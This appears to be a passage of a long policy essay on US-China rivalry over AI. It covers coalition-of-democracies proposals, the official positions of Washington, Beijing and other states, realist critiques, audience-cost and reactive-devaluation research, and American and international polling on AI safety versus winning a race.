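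Mueller lists reassurance, for instance through transparency or technology-sharing, as one way to avert such attacks. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States neither to race for AGI nor to restrain progress towards it. They suggest it concentrate on making its AI industry resilient and countering hostile uses of AI, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops.

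The terms of the eventual deal are also unclear. Aschenbrenner's deal would include a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's 2024 essay, by contrast, hoped that democracies would use superior AI to win the "information war" and provide channels that autocracies could not block. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* is named after this ambition. In January 2026 he wanted democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His June essay says each coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. A Chinese leader could reasonably ask whether the Communist Party would survive such a deal.

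The United States and China reached their few agreements on AI without waiting for an American victory. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the most significant result of their talks. In September 2026, when Chinese models were only months behind, the two countries agreed to an incident channel. Both agreements are modest, and Anthropic could reply that a larger lead would have produced more. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, goes further in *The Coalition*, which lists enemies who fought on the same side against a worse one, including the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But the Japanese army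 was already in China, whereas the American president does not believe that superintelligence threatens anyone.

### The countries left outside

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) of the Toda Peace Institute takes Amodei's warnings seriously and welcomes his call for binding regulation at home, but objects that the dangers cross the coalition's borders. An engineered virus would spread through allied and hostile countries alike. Ryan adds that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may well be outside the coalition, and that governments are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Poor countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences are among the most exposed, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

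Ryan and Aschenbrenner draw opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that the non-proliferation regime worked because American power backed it. Ryan stresses that the treaty and its inspections applied to rivals as well as friends. He proposes a UN process on verifying frontier AI and an authority, broader than any one coalition, that could restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that inspections are hard to agree on, and recalls that in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

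Amodei wants the coalition to grow, ideally until it includes the whole world. A small group can usually agree faster than the United Nations, which is an advantage if powerful AI is a year or two away. But a coalition without China cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, so it does not solve the problem that made Aschenbrenner distrust treaties.

### Coalition or nation

None of the four premises gives any nation a special claim to loyalty, and Amodei says he has no animus towards China. He ranks it first among his worries because it combines strong AI with autocracy and high-tech surveillance, and he expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the result. The Current Affairs essay calls this nationalism because he treats China as an existential threat instead of a country of human beings like any other. But most of his stated objections would disappear if China became a democracy, whereas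 a nationalist would still mind their own country being second. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", a statement that does not depend on how China is governed.

The distinction is less clear when the question is which democracy should lead. Aschenbrenner writes that "The United States must lead". In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every leading laboratory is American, and American AI is "the backbone of the global economy". Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies should put America's national security first. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the technology, but Amodei's plan gives them no vote on what American laboratories build.

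The coalition would therefore depend heavily on whoever governs in Washington. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. An ally that had built its hospitals or cyber defences around those models would have had to wait. An American president can also sell chips to the adversary or refuse to slow down, as Trump has done. The argument for a democratic lead depends on how strong the safeguards are on the democracy that holds it, and Amodei's proposals to strengthen them are not yet law.

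The difference between a coalition of democracies and an American bid for supremacy is even harder to see from Beijing. The same export controls serve both, and China's commerce ministry read Amodei's September essay as a plan for hegemony. Some Americans see it that way too. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that people who favour the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he thinks the strategy goes against America's own security interests.

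An argument about regimes may even be harder to negotiate over than a nationalist one. Two nations that both want to be first can sometimes settle for equal limits. But if China's form of government is the danger, only changing it would remove the danger, and the Chinese Communist Party cannot offer that.

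## The official positions of Washington, Beijing and other states

Private supporters of a democratic lead in AI can recommend terms to China, but only governments can agree to them. By December 2026 the main governments had published what they want from AI and from one another. The United States wants to dominate the technology and rejects global regulation. China objects to dominance by any one country and calls for common rules under the United Nations. Judging by these positions, nationalism is an obstacle mainly on the American side, but the two governments' conduct has differed less than their stated positions.

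### Washington

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan begins, as quoted in Asia Times, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It reasons that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. In its epigraph, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative.

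Under the plan reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), Washington would export American chips, models and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and keep adversaries from using American inventions. It would press allies to copy its export controls. If they sold China what American firms could not sell there, Washington would consider tariffs and rules covering foreign goods made with American technology. American diplomats would promote American values and resist Chinese influence in the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies.

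The document acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on controlling AI and government tests for its use in cyberattacks and weapons. But it treats safety as a national task and gives this work to American agencies, partly on the grounds that the risks in American models show what adversaries will soon have.

The administration had already refused to sign a common statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Sixty-two countries signed it, including China, but Britain also declined, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as VOA reported. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies,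 according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025). A British spokesman quoted by Newsday (2025) thought the text covered national security too little, and insisted that Britain's decision was about "our own national interest".

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. He gave the fullest account of the reasons at the New Delhi summit five months later. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, and other officials make three main arguments:

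- **Self-government.** Kratsios holds that rules for AI must serve the needs of particular peoples and so "must be local". Joining an international regime could mean a "sacrifice of national self-determination". Trump had put the democratic form of this argument to the UN General Assembly in 2018, when he refused to surrender sovereignty to an "unelected, unaccountable, global bureaucracy". Voters can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they cannot remove a UN agency.
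- **Fear of stifling industry.** Kratsios thinks that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and keep poor countries out of the AI economy. His example is nuclear power, whose promise went unrealised for decades because people were afraid of it.
- **Distrust of international bodies.** The White House does not want to give authority over standards to organisations that Russia and China can influence, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The drafters of the Action Plan complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

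Only the last of these depends on rivalry with China. Even if China had no AI industry, an American government with these beliefs would refuse to put its companies under a UN regulator. It would also have little reason to fear the dangers that such a regulator would address. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects the American position to scepticism about large-scale risks, and recalls that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Ending the rivalry would therefore remove only part of Washington's resistance.

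The argument from self-government is nationalist in Miller's sense, since it rests on a nation's claim to rule itself. It is a respectable argument, which a Brazilian could also use against Washington. But it fits badly with Washington's aim of dominance. If rules for AI must be local, the United States has no better claim than the United Nations to set world standards, and no obvious right to punish allies whose trade policies differ from its own.

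Washington has cooperated more than its speeches suggest, and will make arrangements with other states provided nobody gains authority over it. It signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China and about ninety other countries and organisations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the text refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and describes a possible opening for cooperation of that kind. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". In September Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

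Trump restated his opposition in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but reports of his wording differ. He opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to the White House press pool reports in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for strict American laws, since an objection to robust regulation would apply to Congress as much as to the UN. In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

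### Beijing

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative would give every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and the disruption of supply chains, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for developers to keep AI under human control and for states not to use it to interfere in one another's affairs.

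China published an action plan for AI in July 2025, three days after the American one. It included proposals on shared infrastructure, open-source models, safety testing and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, to be based there.

That body now exists as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to dWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*, twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, helped found it in July 2026. Its membership is small for an organisation meant to serve the whole world, and less than a third of the number that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China has promised developing countries thousands of training places and wider technical cooperation. These promises give governments a reason to join, but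 they do not restrain anyone who builds dangerous systems.

At the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi argued that AI should not become the property of one dominant country and criticised the excessive use of national security as a reason to restrict Chinese technology. He also called for shared governance rules and technical standards, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes in its report on a similar appeal he made in November. By then the Foreign Ministry was describing AI as a shared resource for humanity and opposing political or ideological divisions over it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

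There is a good case for much of this. Most countries have neither advanced chips nor a leading laboratory, yet they will have to live with what American and Chinese companies build. Rules written only by the producers will probably favor them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, while spending on the AI capacity of developing countries remained tiny.

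Each principle also suits China. Equal access would mean ending American chip controls. A ban on exclusive blocs would rule out Amodei's coalition of democracies, and non-interference would protect the Communist Party's use of AI for surveillance at home. The CSIS analysts think the Party sees UN-based governance as an opportunity to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, especially as Washington withdraws from international bodies. Kratsios's absence from serious negotiation makes this easier. Washington fears Chinese influence over AI standards, but it gives up its own influence by refusing to help write them.

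China's conduct has also moved away from the initiative. The government had opposed barriers in the AI supply chain, but on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, and would restrict the overseas deployment of some models. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

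The draft is milder than the American controls. Foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps, technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse and that it expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable. That may be true, but American officials also justify their controls as a way to prevent misuse, and Beijing has never accepted that justification.

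### States between the two

Other governments cannot hope to dominate AI, so most ask for access to it and some protection from its suppliers. Their common term for this is "sovereign AI." The Dutch government launched an international AI strategy in July 2026 that treats dependence on non-European providers as a weakness in economic and security policy. India has concentrated on applying AI to public services in 22 languages, without trying to build every component itself. Researchers at Brookings and a European partner recommend this approach and advise governments to identify where they depend on foreign suppliers, then spread that dependence among several of them.

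Washington and Beijing both promote their AI to other countries. Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning the best available technology, preferably American. He offered loans, volunteers to help install the technology, and a scheme to combine local companies' products with American ones. He promised, "They build it; it's yours." Buyers may remember that Washington withdrew Anthropic's best models in June. China offers training, finance for infrastructure, and cheap open models, which Beijing cannot withdraw once customers have downloaded them.

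In *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann (2026) says he thinks complete AI sovereignty is impossible. He finds the same reasoning behind Chinese data rules, European regulation and American export controls, which is that AI is too important to leave to global markets. He answers the American argument from self-determination by saying that a state does not give up its independence when it signs an arms control treaty, since "Cooperation is an exercise of sovereignty, not its antithesis." The essay, published in China Daily, suits Beijing, although its criticism of fragmentation also applies to China.

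BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, calls for a "multipolar" digital world in which no country controls the technology. Its leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and endorsed a central role for the UN. GIGA describes the group as a counterweight to rich countries' dominance of technology and as a self-appointed representative of those left behind. Its members have different reasons for agreeing. Russia needs partners because sanctions have cut off its supply of chips, Brazil wants closer cooperation among developing countries, and India competes with China for influence over them. They agree that American dominance is undesirable, but it would be much harder for them to agree on what inspectors may see in a Chinese laboratory.

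Several American partners have sided with Washington on supply. In November 2026, the United States and eight other governments agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The US administration agreed to this common action with a smaller group even though it considers global rules an affront to self-determination.

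### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN has created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to give each of them a voice. The General Assembly held a launch meeting for the Dialogue in September 2025, which the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes as a debate on AI's social, economic and scientific effects. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to hold another in New York in May 2027. It cannot make binding rules, so the centralised control that Kratsios rejects is only something the UN might build later. Countries could take part in these talks without accepting it.

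Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, urging countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and set up independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also asked for openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that poorer states could share.

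The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. In February, Kratsios had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Fear probably did deprive the world of some cheap electricity, but accidents caused much of that fear, and an industry that wants public trust has reason to prevent them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

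On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, a smaller group signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. But it sets no common limits on risk, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

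The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China may have stayed out because it prefers to work through the UN, or because it saw the declaration as a Western initiative, but its absence fits poorly with Xi's call for shared rules. The six governments that signed have little legal power over the most important AI laboratories. Three of the largest American companies accepted the declaration even though their own government did not, so national loyalty did not stop them from making a weak international promise.

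### Carr, Morgenthau and the language of humanity

The British historian E. H. Carr would have read all these declarations with suspicion. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he attacked the doctrine of a "harmony of interests", the belief that what benefits the leading nation benefits everyone. Powerful groups use this doctrine "in perfect sincerity" to justify their position, according to a passage quoted in Domsalla's notes on the book. Carr thought that successful nations easily mistake their own interest for the world's.

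Kratsios closed his New Delhi speech by promising that American AI would lead a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind". He expects American companies to win in open competition and wants other countries to open their markets to them. Carr's favourite example was Victorian free trade, which British economists recommended to everyone when British factories were the most advanced. Free trade brought wealth to other countries, but Germans and Americans with young industries had reason to doubt that it served them equally. An Indian developer could have similar doubts about competing with companies that plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in a year.

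In Shanghai, Xi described AI as a "symphony of international cooperation". Carr expected dominant nations to preach solidarity and their challengers to answer with nationalism, but in AI the United States leads and invokes self-determination, while China, the challenger, appeals to the world community. Carr's explanation still holds, because each government recommends the arrangement under which it would do best, and the country in second place has the most to gain from equal access. China is by far the strongest member in AI of the organisation in Shanghai, so its appeals to solidarity there closely match Carr's original description.

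In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar who helped found American realism, worried about "nationalistic universalism", in which one nation claims the right to impose its own values on all the rest. He distinguished it from the older, less ambitious nationalism, which wanted a state for each nation and could accept that others wanted the same. Older nationalists could end a dispute by agreeing on a border, but there is no such natural stopping point when two nations each claim to speak for humanity.

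Kratsios likened American AI to the revolution of 1776, and the Action Plan calls for open models founded on American values to become global standards. Kratsios also offered foreign buyers, who are free to decline, models adapted to their languages and cultures "without embedded political orthodoxies". That phrase comes close to the mistake Morgenthau described, because it can imply that other people's values are orthodoxies and American ones are neutral.

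The charge fits Beijing less well. Xi's image of a symphony includes every political system, and the 2023 initiative does not ask other countries to adopt Chinese socialism. Beijing does treat each state's authority over its own territory as a universal principle, which protects democracies' right to govern themselves but also shields dictators from criticism. This position is closer to the older nationalism Morgenthau described, and may be easier to negotiate with. How far the two countries' values differ is a separate question.

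One weakness of Carr's test is that almost every government fails it. States rarely propose rules that harm them, and a rule that helps China may also help Barbados. Neither Carr nor Morgenthau concluded that common rules were pointless, and E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* points out that both engaged extensively with ideas of global reform. Better evidence of a government's sincerity would be its acceptance of a rule that goes against its own interests. Washington could accept a binding limit on its own companies, for example, and Beijing could admit foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories. Neither had offered to do so by early December 2026.

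## Whether nationalist language binds politicians and moves the public

A government could want a rule that limits its own AI companies and still reject it, because voters would see accepting it as surrender. Critics of the race narrative fear that years of talk about beating China have created this problem. Realists doubt that speeches matter that much, since leaders often denounce a rival one month and bargain with it the next. Political scientists have studied this question for decades in disputes over territory and arms, and pollsters have now asked the public versions of it about AI.

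### Two audiences

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played at two tables. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table, and at the other with the domestic voters, parties, companies and officials whose support they need. Each country has what Putnam called a win-set, the range of agreements its home audience would accept, and two governments can make a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

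Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing would admit inspectors to its laboratories if Washington lifted at least 20 per cent of its chip controls, and that lifting up to 30 per cent would be politically acceptable in the United States. Any number from 20 to 30 would work. If the president then promises a rally never to lift more than 10 per cent, no number works, even though both leaders may still want an agreement. A milder promise that lowered the American limit to 22 per cent could help the president, because Beijing would have to settle for close to the least it could accept. Leaders therefore have a reason to limit their own options in public, but they sometimes set limits that rule out a deal.

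The political damage from breaking such a promise is called an audience cost, an idea from a 1994 article by James Fearon. A leader who threatens a rival in public and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home. The rival knows this, so it takes a public threat more seriously than a private one. Trager (2024) argues in *A Preference for War* that aggressive public language can make a state more credible and rally its citizens, but it also makes it harder for the adversary to compromise.

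Audience costs could hurt or help an agreement on AI. A president who has promised to beat China may lose support at home for slowing down. But audience costs may also give foreigners some reason to believe a president's public promise to slow down, because being caught speeding up could lose the president support.

### What Chinese citizens punish

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested whether Chinese leaders, who do not face national elections, lose public approval when they fail to act on a threat. They ran two survey experiments in China on the country's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster,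 or vague threats that the government did not act on.

Most talk of an AI race is closer to bluster than to a specific promise. A promise to win sets no deadline and no measure of victory, so a leader could sign a safety agreement and still claim to be winning. A specific promise, such as never to sell China a particular chip, would be harder to abandon. The experiments suggest that critics of race language should worry more about how specific it is than how forceful it is.

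Li and Chen (2018) also found, in a series of experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, that empty threats and empty commitments both brought the government substantial disapproval, because respondents worried about China's reputation abroad. This is mildly encouraging for arms control, because some Chinese citizens would disapprove if Beijing publicly promised restraint in AI and broke its word. However, they would have to know about the breach, and a government can hide a training run more easily than a naval retreat.

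Other research looks at how a Chinese leader could back down safely. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan and varied how the government justified a concession. In this experiment, which Quek and Johnston ran in 2015, four approaches looked promising:

- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- invoking China's identity as a peaceful nation
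- citing the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

American military threats could have the opposite effect, making the public more hostile and a retreat more difficult.

At least three of the four would suit AI. Beijing already presents itself as a champion of peaceful development and UN governance, so it could describe limits on dangerous AI as its own policy instead of a concession to Washington. The warning about threats is a reason to avoid the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour. An American ultimatum might make it harder for a Chinese leader to stop a superintelligence project, even one the leader already wanted to stop.

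These experiments concern force and disputed territory, which people care about before any official speaks. Slowing a training run gives up no territory, and many citizens might never notice it. People in an authoritarian state may also hide their views from pollsters, and even honest disapproval in a questionnaire is much weaker than the pressure needed to change Xi's mind.

### Whether a hawk can slow down more cheaply

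In the United States, the penalty for conciliation depends heavily on who offers it. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran an experiment in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens. Respondents read about a fictional president in office in 2027, during a tense period in relations with China. The researchers varied his party and whether he was a hawk, who favours confrontation, or a dove, who favours cooperation. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had left things as they were.

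The gesture raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage, both lost support, the dove more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the dove still lost support, but the hawk gained some. Respondents were more willing to believe that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they came to see such a hawk as a moderate.

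If voters treat AI in the same way, a president who has described AI as a race, as Trump has, could sign a pacing agreement with much less political damage than a politician who had always wanted one. But Richards acted alone, so his gesture resembles a one-sided slowdown more than a joint one, and an agreement that also restrained China might do a president much less harm. Respondents had also only just learned about Richards, whereas most Americans made up their minds about Trump long ago. Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump's hawkishness might help him make peace with North Korea, but three other political scientists argued in a companion article that he could not count on it.

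A foreign partner may see a hawk differently than the public at home does. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. Ronald Reagan needed his reputation as a hard-liner to win support at home for improving relations with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev faced no comparable electorate, so he could act on his wish to cooperate, and his obvious sincerity made him an attractive partner for Reagan. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s, with Menachem Begin as the elected hawk and Anwar Sadat as the unelected dove. Both rivalries ended well, so we can't use them to estimate how often such pairs fail.

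Trump fits the role of the elected hawk. It is doubtful that Xi is a dove, although he has spoken more seriously than Trump about keeping AI under human control. Goldfien also thinks that public opinion matters little to a leader voters cannot remove, and that the senior officials who can restrain some autocrats know enough about foreign affairs to judge an agreement for themselves. Li and Chen, by contrast, found that Chinese citizens have several ways to show displeasure. Both could be right if public anger makes a retreat unpleasant for Xi without endangering his position.

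### The same plan under another name

People also think less of a proposal when an opponent made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) demonstrated it in three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by their own government lower if they believed that Palestinians had written it. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. The third examined whether people also understand a plan's terms differently when an opponent proposes them.

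In the second study, Jewish hawks thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. A plan can therefore lose support because a domestic opponent proposed it, much as it can when the proposal comes from a foreign one.

Amodei's September essay had both handicaps, since Beijing sees him as an American and many of Trump's supporters see him as an adversary. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone rejected the essay for these reasons. China's commerce ministry would have disliked tighter chip controls no matter who proposed them. A researcher could separate the effect of the author's identity from that of the chip proposals by showing Chinese readers the pacing plan without the passages on chips, attributed to an American executive for some readers and to a professor in Beijing for others.

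Distrusting a rival's plan can also be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat an enemy's support for it as information. A Chinese official who cannot tell what outside evaluators would learn inside a laboratory has good reason to ask why an American company wants them there. Clearer terms would reduce some of this suspicion, whereas having someone else propose the plan would reduce only the part that comes from prejudice.

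### What Americans want from AI

Despite many speeches about an AI race with China, more Americans want the government to give high priority to human control of AI than to competing with China. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view, including 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent of adults thought development was too slow. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

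These questions let people want everything at once. Pollsters who ask only about American leadership get what looks like a stronger nationalist answer. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded from a survey of 2,000 people that the public gave a "resounding yes" to treating AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults, gives a much cooler impression. Yet most of the difference comes from where each organisation drew the line:

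| | Strictest available count | Looser count |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 37% rated US leadership 10 out of 10 | 72% rated it 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 43% called it extremely or very important | 77% called it at least somewhat important |

Most Americans would like their country to lead, and roughly four in ten feel strongly about it. RAND emphasised its figure for the larger group, and Pew its figure for the smaller one. In the Pew survey, strong feeling was more common among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent), and among people over 65 (56 per cent) than adults under 30 (26 per cent).

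Few Americans see the lead that some defenders of racing want to protect. Pew found that only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported that respondents in important allied countries increasingly saw China as the leader too. American models were in fact still the most capable. Voters who believe their country is already behind may be more afraid of slowing down than the facts warrant.

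Survey questions that force a choice are more useful, because an agreement on AI would require one. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a survey of 2,702 registered voters for the polling company Change Research. When made to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, most voters in another of the company's surveys had wanted safety but also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

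Trump's supporters are divided over whether to put AI safety ahead of beating China. In a May 2026 poll, those who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42 per cent preferring safe AI and 42 per cent preferring, in line with the president's rhetoric, to develop it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54 per cent put safe and well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

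Slowing down is less popular than regulating. In September, 63 per cent of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Wording may explain only part of the difference between the two polls. People may hear "stricter rules" as a limit on companies and "falling behind" as a loss for the country, but the polls also differed in date and respondents, and Trump had attacked the slowdown just before the second appeared.

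None of these questions describes the agreement that advocates of joint pacing want, in which China also slows down. Asking people whether they would accept falling behind assumes that China would not slow down. People might be more supportive of a verified joint slowdown, though distrust would remain a problem. In an earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling organisation, 74 per cent of Americans, including 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

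Americans distrust China but do not want to cut every tie with it. Almost eight in ten thought in May 2026 that China wanted to be the dominant world leader, but they also wanted a strong trading relationship and lower tariffs, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). In a survey by the think tank American Compass, even people it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55 to 24 per cent. A president who bargains with Beijing therefore faces a public that is suspicious but used to doing business with a rival.

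### What people want elsewhere

Comparable evidence from China is scarce. The best is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they thought was better. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg could then estimate how much each feature mattered to respondents.

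Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance.

The countries differed more over who should make the rules. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because their countries are strong competitors. The Chinese result also contrasts with Beijing's campaign for rules made at the UN. Chinese leaders might have to persuade their public, or they might feel free to ignore it.

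The proposals did not name China or the United States as a partner, so the results don't show how Americans would feel about a treaty with China. The survey also predates the OpenAI accident of July 2026. Even so, it weakens the claim that voters everywhere demand a race. The preference for safety over innovation in the United States was among the strongest of the seven countries.

### Whether the race framing changes minds

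To find out whether the language of a race with China changes public opinion, researchers would have to describe the same AI policy to one group as part of that race, to another as a response to a shared problem, and to a third with no framing, then compare the answers. Very few have tried anything like this.

America's New Majority Project came nearest to testing whether nationalist language moves the public. It asked people how fast the United States should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then repeated the question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, a large shift for a few sentences, though only to 33 per cent. But everyone heard the same one-sided prompt, so some may have given the answer the pollster seemed to want, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

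*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The survey was commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns for limits on AI, and polls often produce results their sponsors welcome. However, independent pollsters have found much the same, which makes this result more believable.

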